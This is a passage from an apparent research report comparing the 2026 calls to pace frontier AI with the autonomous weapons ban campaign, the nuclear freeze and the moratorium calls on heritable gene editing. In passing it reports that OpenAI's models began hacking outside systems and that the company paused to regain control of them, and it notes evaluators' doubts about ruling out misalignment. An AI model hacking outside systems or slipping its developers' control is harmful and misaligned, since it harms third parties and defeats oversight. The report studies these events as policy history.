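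These halts slightly weaken the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. OpenAI stopped for eleven days while preparing to sell shares to the public. But it did so to regain control of its own systems, which took much less time than the year or two Amodei wanted for research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company with such a system can obey an order to pause more easily, but its rivals still cannot see whether it has done so.

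The companies have made more progress on proposing limits than on restraint. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies might, for example, keep perplexity the same and do more reinforcement learning.

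Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July letter. Four months later, without waiting for the American government, they were arguing in public about how to build one of the tools the letter had called for. Any enforceable limit would need a tool of this kind, and they could settle part of their disagreement by experiment.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

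- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Congress had not passed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on building data centres either. The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Amodei had asked for, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September, he estimated that the danger he feared could arrive before then. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

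### Did the earlier calls help?

Neither the employees nor the executives give the 2023 letter much credit. Amodei linked to it in his September essay but said that slowing AI "made little sense back then". He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. He compared studying 2023 models for alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria, because those models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. The OpenAI employee viemccoy called the July letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". None of the other signatories Mowshowitz quotes credits an earlier call.

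Amodei's objection resembles Carl Shulman's case for saving a pause until it is most useful, and it may well be right about training safer models. But it does not show that calling for a pause in 2023 was useless. The 2023 letter's organisers wanted laboratories to use the six months to write shared safety rules. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement that the world still lacked the means to slow AI together, and working on those means would have been one good use of the six months.

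Amodei's first two steps look much like the 2023 letter's request for shared rules and outside audits, but they more likely drew on the work of METR, which had spent years testing the companies' models and which he named as a possible evaluator. He also cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. OpenAI had raised the idea of pacing before the 2023 letter, so that idea did not start with the campaigners either.

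More of the continuity is in people and reasoning. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed both the 2025 superintelligence statement and the July letter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, the same reason the organisers of the 2023 and 2025 calls had given for theirs. Schulman could have got the idea from economics or from colleagues, so the similarity suggests shared reasoning but is not evidence that the earlier calls influenced him. By the July letter's first evening, 350 OpenAI employees had signed it, while none are known to have been among the early signatories in 2023.

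The move from "pause" to "pace" could mean that the earlier calls did harm, since a drafter who shared Mowshowitz's regrets about the 2023 letter would naturally choose another word. It could also mean that a radical demand had made a moderate one easier to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei rejects pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" before proposing speed limits on AI that improves itself. But he had been calling a halt extreme since October 2023, and for most of that time he did not ask the industry to slow down. If he had needed only a more radical demand to reject, he could have proposed pacing years earlier.

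### What else changed in 2026

The automation of AI research best explains the timing of these calls, because people inside the companies could watch it happening. Anthropic cited it in June, the employees cited it in July and Amodei put it first in September. According to company figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 per cent of the code.

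The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain Anthropic's June call, because it happened afterwards. It became public about a week before the July letter, probably encouraged some people to sign, and was the second of Amodei's two reasons in September. Mowshowitz already wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, but before the break-in he would have opposed forcing laboratories to slow down immediately. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models. The break-in shifted his focus from preparing to acting, a change similar to the one between the July letter and Amodei's essay.

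Public hostility to AI is a weaker explanation, at least for the timing. Large majorities of Americans told pollsters in 2023 and 2025 they favoured slowing AI, and the companies carried on. Anger about data centres and lost jobs may have made politicians more attentive since then. Congressional elections on 3 November may have made executives keener to look responsible, but Altman and Brockman published their proposal four weeks after the vote, and Kaplan replied a few days later. If the elections had been the main reason, the companies should have lost interest after the vote.

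Commercial motives are harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company benefits if a slowdown keeps its rivals behind it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that even the June call was genuine. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering that same month, which is consistent with a commercial motive.

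Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei even though their companies stood to gain less from fixed positions, but agreeing required little of them. The employees who signed the July letter are better evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because some worked at Google and Meta, which had long been publicly traded. According to Basu, Altman also delayed OpenAI's public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

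A commercial motive seems to explain the details of the companies' proposals better than their decision to speak, since a company can sincerely fear its technology and still prefer rules that leave it a lot of freedom. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

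Amodei's two reasons concern events that would have happened without the 2023 letter. He and the July signatories spoke within weeks of the break-in, and few of them had any known connection to the earlier campaigns. This timing suggests that the failed calls did little to prompt the new ones. They may have done more to help the new calls get a hearing, because reporters and legislators had heard the idea of an AI slowdown for three years and already understood why a company might want its rivals to stop first.

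### How far campaigners trust the companies

Many campaigners do not see executives who call for restraint as allies, though such executives could give them the powerful support they lacked in 2023. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published a new one calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to withdraw its promise to pause. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

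The signatories include Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the 2023 pause letter; the computer scientist Judea Pearl; the psychologist Steven Pinker; and some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They agree only that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation, and some of them would oppose a pause. The campaigners among them evidently did not regard Amodei's essay as a late victory, though he asked for more restraint than any head of a leading laboratory had before.

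They also had reasons to distrust the other companies. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Musk's record since 2023 was not much more reassuring.

Amodei has offered to let others check what Anthropic does, mainly through outside evaluators. In October one such evaluator, METR, reviewed part of the company's report on the risks from its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

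## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

In April 2013, ten years before the 2023 letter, a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. They demanded that governments ban fully autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 letter, published an open letter in support. No other public call for restraint on AI has lasted as long, so this one best shows what happens after governments refuse many times.

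### What the campaigners wanted to stop

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft of December 2025, government experts at the UN provisionally agreed that the term covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

This description covers a drone that a soldier sends out to attack whatever its software recognises as a tank, but not a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire. Many weapons are harder to classify. In Ukraine, a pilot may pick the target and leave the last part of the flight to software, so that jamming the radio link does not stop the attack. Since the 1980s, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few people want to ban those.

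Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed the 2015 letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years and cheap enough to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk both signed the letter. Hassabis did not sign the 2023 letter, which called on his own company to stop some of its work. A weapons ban would have required DeepMind to give up very little.

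Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, came closest to requesting a pause. In May 2013 he asked every country to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using autonomous weapons until governments had agreed on rules for them.

### Why the talks stalled

Governments took up the issue quickly. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties, agreed to discuss it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, after which the members set up a formal group of governmental experts.

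The convention contains general terms, and its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, which encouraged campaigners to think members could do the same for autonomous weapons. But members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol, and they have not adopted a new one since 2003.

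Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States prefers voluntary standards. Some defenders of the weapons add that accurate machines might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. Most governments at the talks reply that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind.

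In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they prohibit nothing and are not binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the decisions of the 2021 review conference missed opportunities. In 2023 the members gave the expert group its first three-year mandate and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament. The group needed the full three years. The convention's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

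### What accumulated without a ban

The number of supportive governments rose throughout, though people counted support for different things at different times.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| August 2020 | 30 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| February 2023 | 32, all Latin American or Caribbean | Urgent negotiation of a binding agreement |
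| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiation based on the experts' draft text |
| March 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiation based on the experts' draft text |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding agreement, or openness to one |

Campaigners compiled the first two figures. The third comes from the ICRC and the fourth from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the count rose from over 40 states to over 70 in a single week of talks. A group of African states joined that week, so the rise partly reflects one collective decision. The last figure is the campaign's own count, from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

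About half the world's states now accept the idea of a ban, well above the third at which a norm usually starts to spread quickly. But it has not spread to the countries that make the most weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first in November 2023 by 164 to 5, according to the ICRC. The full Assembly passed another by 166 to 3 in December 2024. On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5 in favour, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

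The majority of governments has stayed about the same size, but in 2023 it stressed that the world urgently needed to act, and in 2026 it called for negotiations on an agreement. The United States supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the 2026 one, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. It had already opposed a broader resolution on military AI that resembled one it supported in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States objected because the resolution could lead towards global governance of the technology. President Trump's return to office explains this reversal better than anything the campaigners did.

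The years of talks also produced a draft, which the 42 states called a sufficient basis for negotiation in *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025). They wrote that it had benefited from the expertise of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. The organisers of the 2023 letter never received such direct acknowledgement from governments. When the expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text understated the progress, but judged it good enough to start from.

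Some governments also began working in other forums, holding regional conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Manila in 2023. In May 2025 the General Assembly held consultations in New York that were open to countries outside the convention. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI in general since 2023. This wider attention gives campaigners more places to be heard, but it also spreads governments' attention over many issues besides autonomous weapons.

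### The decision of 21 November 2026

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates still cited that deadline in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The two leaders repeated their request in August 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people.

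Two months later Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The chair of the relevant committee then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

The members met in Geneva from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, but the successive wordings it reports are specific enough to be useful.

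1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was a promise to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, and it no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
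5. Russia still objected. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The members adopted the last version. The expert group will develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. As Løvold points out, Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules under the convention.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant step forward. Negotiators told NPR it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Max Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

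The call for a treaty by 2026 failed because governments had not even agreed to negotiate one. After three years, and despite a large majority's support, the decision goes only slightly further than the 2023 mandate. It allows experts to write the instrument itself, whereas before they could only formulate "elements of an instrument".

### What armies did meanwhile

In 2013 campaigners were mostly warning about weapons that did not exist. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone capable of autonomous attack in 2020, but the investigators did not establish that it had chosen a human target by itself. By 2026 Reuters was reporting alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

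People disagree about how common these weapons are. In June 2026 the Red Cross called them "already a reality" and described widespread development and use (ICRC, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*). Activists were more cautious, telling the Associated Press that drones that can strike independently had been used in a few places but that armies had not yet adopted them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, because people differ on whether a drone that only steers itself through the last part of an attack is an autonomous weapon or a guided missile.

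Militaries are moving towards more autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross said a race towards greater autonomy was well under way, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together.

Even a treaty would take time to have an effect. The convention's members adopted their last protocol in 2003, and it entered into force three years later. If the experts finish in late 2028 and governments then move at the same speed, the rules would bind the countries that accept them from about late 2031, eighteen years after the campaign began.

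Delay has made a ban harder for some governments to accept, even as the coalition supporting it has grown. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador told the Associated Press. In 2013 governments could have renounced autonomous weapons without giving up anything their soldiers used. Now some would have to abandon weapons they have already bought, in the middle of wars where the enemy has them too.

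After thirteen years without a treaty, the campaign to ban autonomous weapons has more governments on its side than ever, although most of them give up nothing by voting for a UN resolution. This is good evidence against the idea that repeated refusals exhaust a movement's support. It does little to show that such support arrives in time, and people who want an AI pause expect to have much less time than the weapons campaigners had.

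### Did demanding a ban delay something weaker?

Some scholars thought the campaign was asking for the wrong thing. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would not work and that governments should gradually develop common standards within the existing laws of war. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who are much more sympathetic to regulation, argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign had copied earlier campaigns against land mines and blinding lasers. A treaty could name those weapons because they were particular objects, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. If these critics are right, campaigners may have spent years on an unattainable ban when a weaker agreement was available.

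In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration on human control over weapons, which campaigners thought too weak. Governments might have adopted it before the war in Ukraine made autonomous drones so valuable.

The campaigners answer that a weak agreement can waste the time it is supposed to save. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots said any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, or specified no outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The campaign had already softened its own demand in 2021, when it welcomed the Red Cross's recommendation to ban unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons and regulate the rest (Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*). The more moderate request did not produce a treaty either.

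Events in Geneva also count against the critics. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" even after the majority had stopped insisting on a binding text, so a milder campaign would probably have met the same veto in 2026. It might have done better in 2017, when the United States was less hostile to international rules, but nobody can test that. The demand for a ban evidently did not prevent weaker, voluntary commitments. Governments adopted the guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI that dozens of countries endorsed. By 2026, CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggested that a separate series of summits take over some of the declaration's work. There is little sign that the voluntary commitments slowed anyone down.

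### Leaving the forum

Tegmark wants frustrated governments to take the issue to an assembly where no single country can block the rest. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* includes that move among three options, along with staying in a forum that has probably exhausted its usefulness and relying on a patchwork of voluntary pledges.

Supporters of a land mine ban faced a similar veto in the 1990s. They moved their talks outside the convention and completed their own treaty within about a year, in 1997. The treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian invasion.

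A treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage exports and make some armies more careful even if the major powers didn't join. It would be less useful as a model for restraining frontier AI. Land mines do harm wherever someone lays them, so each country that gives them up makes its own fields safer. But only a few countries can train the most powerful AI models, and an agreement without the United States and China would stop almost none of that work.

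## The nuclear freeze and the calls to halt heritable gene editing

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Neither government agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. Scientists who asked for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing, meaning changes to embryos that descendants would inherit, did not get one either, but hardly anyone has done such editing. Historians know much more about the nuclear freeze than about the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because they can read what American officials wrote about the freeze in private while refusing it in public, whereas governments that refuse the weapons treaty do not publish their internal discussions.

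### What the freeze campaign asked for

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would support them if they asked both superpowers to stop. In April 1980, her institute and three peace groups published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes a four-year plan to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and the wider public, before entering electoral politics.

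Supporters of the freeze moved faster than planned. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze, including 30 of the 33 that Ronald Reagan won in that day's presidential election. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum, and in nearly all of the cities and counties that voted. In polls from 1983, an average of 72 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

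Congress took up the freeze in March 1982, years before the organisers had planned to seek legislation. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution that left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. A week later, Congress authorised money for the new MX missile, as Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

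That result suggests that support for slowing AI in polls may not carry over to elections. Large majorities told pollsters they wanted a freeze, and many of the same people then voted for Reagan, who had refused it. He had also made that choice easier by talking more about peace.

The campaign shrank after 1984 and merged with another peace group in 1987. Cortright (2022), who led that other group in the 1980s, thinks historians exaggerate the decline. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* points out that that group's membership kept growing and that activists began asking Congress for something narrower, to stop paying for nuclear tests. Congress did so in 1992, twelve years after Forsberg's proposal. The campaigners had won a halt to American testing, one of the three activities they had wanted both countries to stop.

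### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty.

The White House took the freeze seriously. In April 1982, the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that it "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of Reagan's presidency. His deputy, Robert McFarlane, ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and told each of them to make at least four public appearances against the freeze within thirty days. Also in April, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

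The administration's change of language could have been a tactic, though. Maar quotes a White House aide who advised the administration to adopt the word "freeze" to "win the propaganda battle". In *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, Peterson (2011) argues from similar memos that officials treated the movement as a domestic political problem. They tried to split its Catholic and evangelical supporters from its secular ones by talking about abortion, and worked harder to limit the political damage than to reduce the number of warheads. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before Reagan's second term, when the treaty was negotiated.

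Funding decisions are better evidence of the freeze campaign's influence than speeches are. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles, but Congress paid for only 50. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on interviews and memoirs to argue that senators demanded serious arms talks in return for even that many. After the 1984 election, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan that Congress would not support important weapons without "meaningful negotiations". This pressure could work whether or not Reagan had changed his mind. But a separate campaign against the MX deserves some of the credit.

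Wittner's best evidence on the INF Treaty concerns protesters in Western Europe, who wanted to keep out new American cruise and Pershing II missiles and remove the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at them. In November 1981, before most Americans had heard of the freeze, Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. He later wrote that this "zero option" came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night of the offer, an American official joked to a leading British campaigner that the government had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

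Officials made the offer in response to a popular movement. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised it, expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and it did. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, so the European protesters' call had failed too. But when Gorbachev became willing to accept the zero option in 1987, six years after the offer, Shultz thought that withdrawing it would be "political dynamite". The treaty removed the missiles the protesters had named.

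Historians who give the movement less credit offer three other explanations. The first is that Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021), Beth Fischer describes a letter Reagan drafted to the Soviet leader in 1981, in which he wrote of a world without nuclear weapons. His secretary of state persuaded him not to send it. The letter is strong evidence that the freeze campaign did not convert him, since he wrote it before the campaign was well known. But his wish to abolish nuclear weapons does not explain why his government began to negotiate more flexibly when it did, and most of his advisers did not share it.

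Supporters of the military build-up have a different explanation. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd", and credited "peace through strength". Reagan had argued in 1982 that the Soviet Union would have little reason to negotiate unless America rebuilt its forces. Without American missiles in Europe, he would have had less to trade. But Fischer, who takes Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons seriously, writes that Reagan misread the Kremlin, which already wanted to end the arms race for military and financial reasons. Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues also denied that American strength had forced them to disarm, though they would have been reluctant to admit it.

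The third explanation, a change of Soviet leadership, fits the timing best. Talks that had stalled for years produced a treaty less than three years after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that most of the boldest proposals in 1987 came from the Soviet side. The decisive one came that February, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield.

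Wittner answers that the peace movement had also influenced Gorbachev. Gorbachev said so in a 1988 interview, when he had good reason to flatter Western campaigners. Notes from a private meeting of Soviet leaders in February 1987 are more convincing, and record him describing his concession as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". But he may have chosen that argument to persuade his colleagues, and world opinion included much more than one American campaign.

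The freeze movement may also have helped create an obstacle to an arms deal. Peterson argues that Reagan announced the missile shield in March 1983 partly to answer the movement. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended missile defence to Reagan as a "uniquely effective reply" to the movement. Disagreement over the shield helped prevent a deal at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. But Reagan had for years disliked leaving Americans undefended, so he might well have proposed a shield without the movement.

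The American and Soviet governments never agreed to the freeze, and much of what they did instead depended on Gorbachev, so Wittner goes too far in claiming that the campaign "succeeded in securing its objectives" by the early 1990s. Claudia Kemper's chapter in the volume by Gassert and colleagues fits the evidence better because it treats the movement as one of several forces that made the treaty possible. The protests made it politically damaging for Reagan's government to refuse to negotiate, and Gorbachev then proved willing to negotiate with it.

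### Three calls about edited embryos

CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, made it much easier to change a chosen piece of DNA. If doctors edit an embryo and it becomes a child, that child can pass the change on, whereas a change to a sick adult's cells ends with that patient. Scientists have called for restraint three times.

| Call | Request | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | No pregnancies from edited embryos; one group also wanted laboratory research on them to stop | An international summit called clinical use irresponsible for now, without declaring a moratorium |
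| March 2019 | A global moratorium on clinical use, perhaps for five years | Scientific academies and the World Health Organization (WHO) opposed clinical use for now, without adopting the moratorium |
| May 2025 | A ten-year global moratorium on clinical use | No binding international moratorium followed that year |

Two groups of scientists made the 2015 calls, writing in *Nature* and *Science* a week apart. The *Nature* group wanted researchers to stop modifying human embryos, even in the laboratory. That request failed almost immediately. A Chinese team published the first such experiment in April, and Britain licensed similar research the next year. The *Science* group wanted scientists to discourage any attempt to produce a gene-edited child. At a summit in Washington that December, the organisers agreed that this would be irresponsible until the method was safe and there was "broad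 societal consensus" for using it. The people who demanded a ban on superintelligence in 2025 set nearly the same two conditions for lifting it.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some had tried and failed to dissuade him, but none warned the public, which helped to keep his work secret.

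The earlier calls had still set a standard for judging He Jiankui. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so. He Jiankui had just published his own ethical principles for editing embryos, which suggests he knew he would have to justify himself. A Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that he served three years in prison and has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

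Four months after the announcement, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable gene editing. Each country would voluntarily forbid such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the case openly and had broad support among its people.

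The leading scientific academies did not adopt this plan. They set up an international commission, which concluded in 2020 that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until the method was reliable, and described how a country might cautiously begin. A co-chair of the WHO's expert committee said a vague moratorium was not the answer. But in July 2019 the WHO's director-general asked for much the same restraint as the *Nature* group, without calling it a moratorium. He asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work until people had properly considered its implications.

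The third call came from three organisations that represent scientists and companies working on gene therapies for existing patients. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cited the lack of safety evidence, the few cases that would need the method, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures. The 2015 chairman of one sponsor, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, was the lead author of the *Nature* article that made the first call. The industry was partly protecting itself, because a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against treatments for sick adults.

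### Why there were so few births

When the sponsors issued the 2025 call, the three children born from embryos He Jiankui edited were still the only publicly known cases of heritable gene editing. In 2019 a Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, said he planned to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he announced no births. If the world had adopted a five-year moratorium in 2019, the visible result would have been about the same.

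The calls deserve only part of the credit, because many countries had already outlawed heritable gene editing. Germany banned it in 1990, and a European convention of 1997 prohibited heritable changes to the genome. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 had possible exceptions. No country expressly permitted it.

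The 2015 calls more plausibly had an influence in the United States. That December, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials with edited embryos, a ban it has to renew every year. The ban faced its most serious challenge in May 2019, when a House subcommittee dropped it from a spending bill. The full committee put it back within weeks, partly because He Jiankui's experiment had shown that the danger was real.

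Doctors also had little reason to break the rules. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it, so few would need editing. A doctor who tried it risked prison and disgrace to help very few patients.

Professional norms against heritable gene editing held while almost nobody stood to profit from breaking them, but commercial interest may now make them harder to maintain. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), published in November, responds to news of "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice and calls for enforceable global governance. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was among the backers of Preventive, a company that aims to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe. The science is also advancing. According to ISCT,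 Chemical & Engineering News reported in June 2026 that a newer technique had corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others.

### What carries over to AI

| | Nuclear freeze | Heritable gene editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to stop | Two governments | Any clinic with the skills | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Cost of stopping | Weapons programmes and defence contracts | Small, because few patients need it | Very large revenues, and possibly military advantage |
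| How others could check | Satellites, earthquake sensors and later inspectors | Poorly; the 2018 pregnancies stayed secret | Large data centres are visible, but better training methods are not |
| Speed of change | Years for each new missile | Years of testing, and decades to see effects on descendants | Months |

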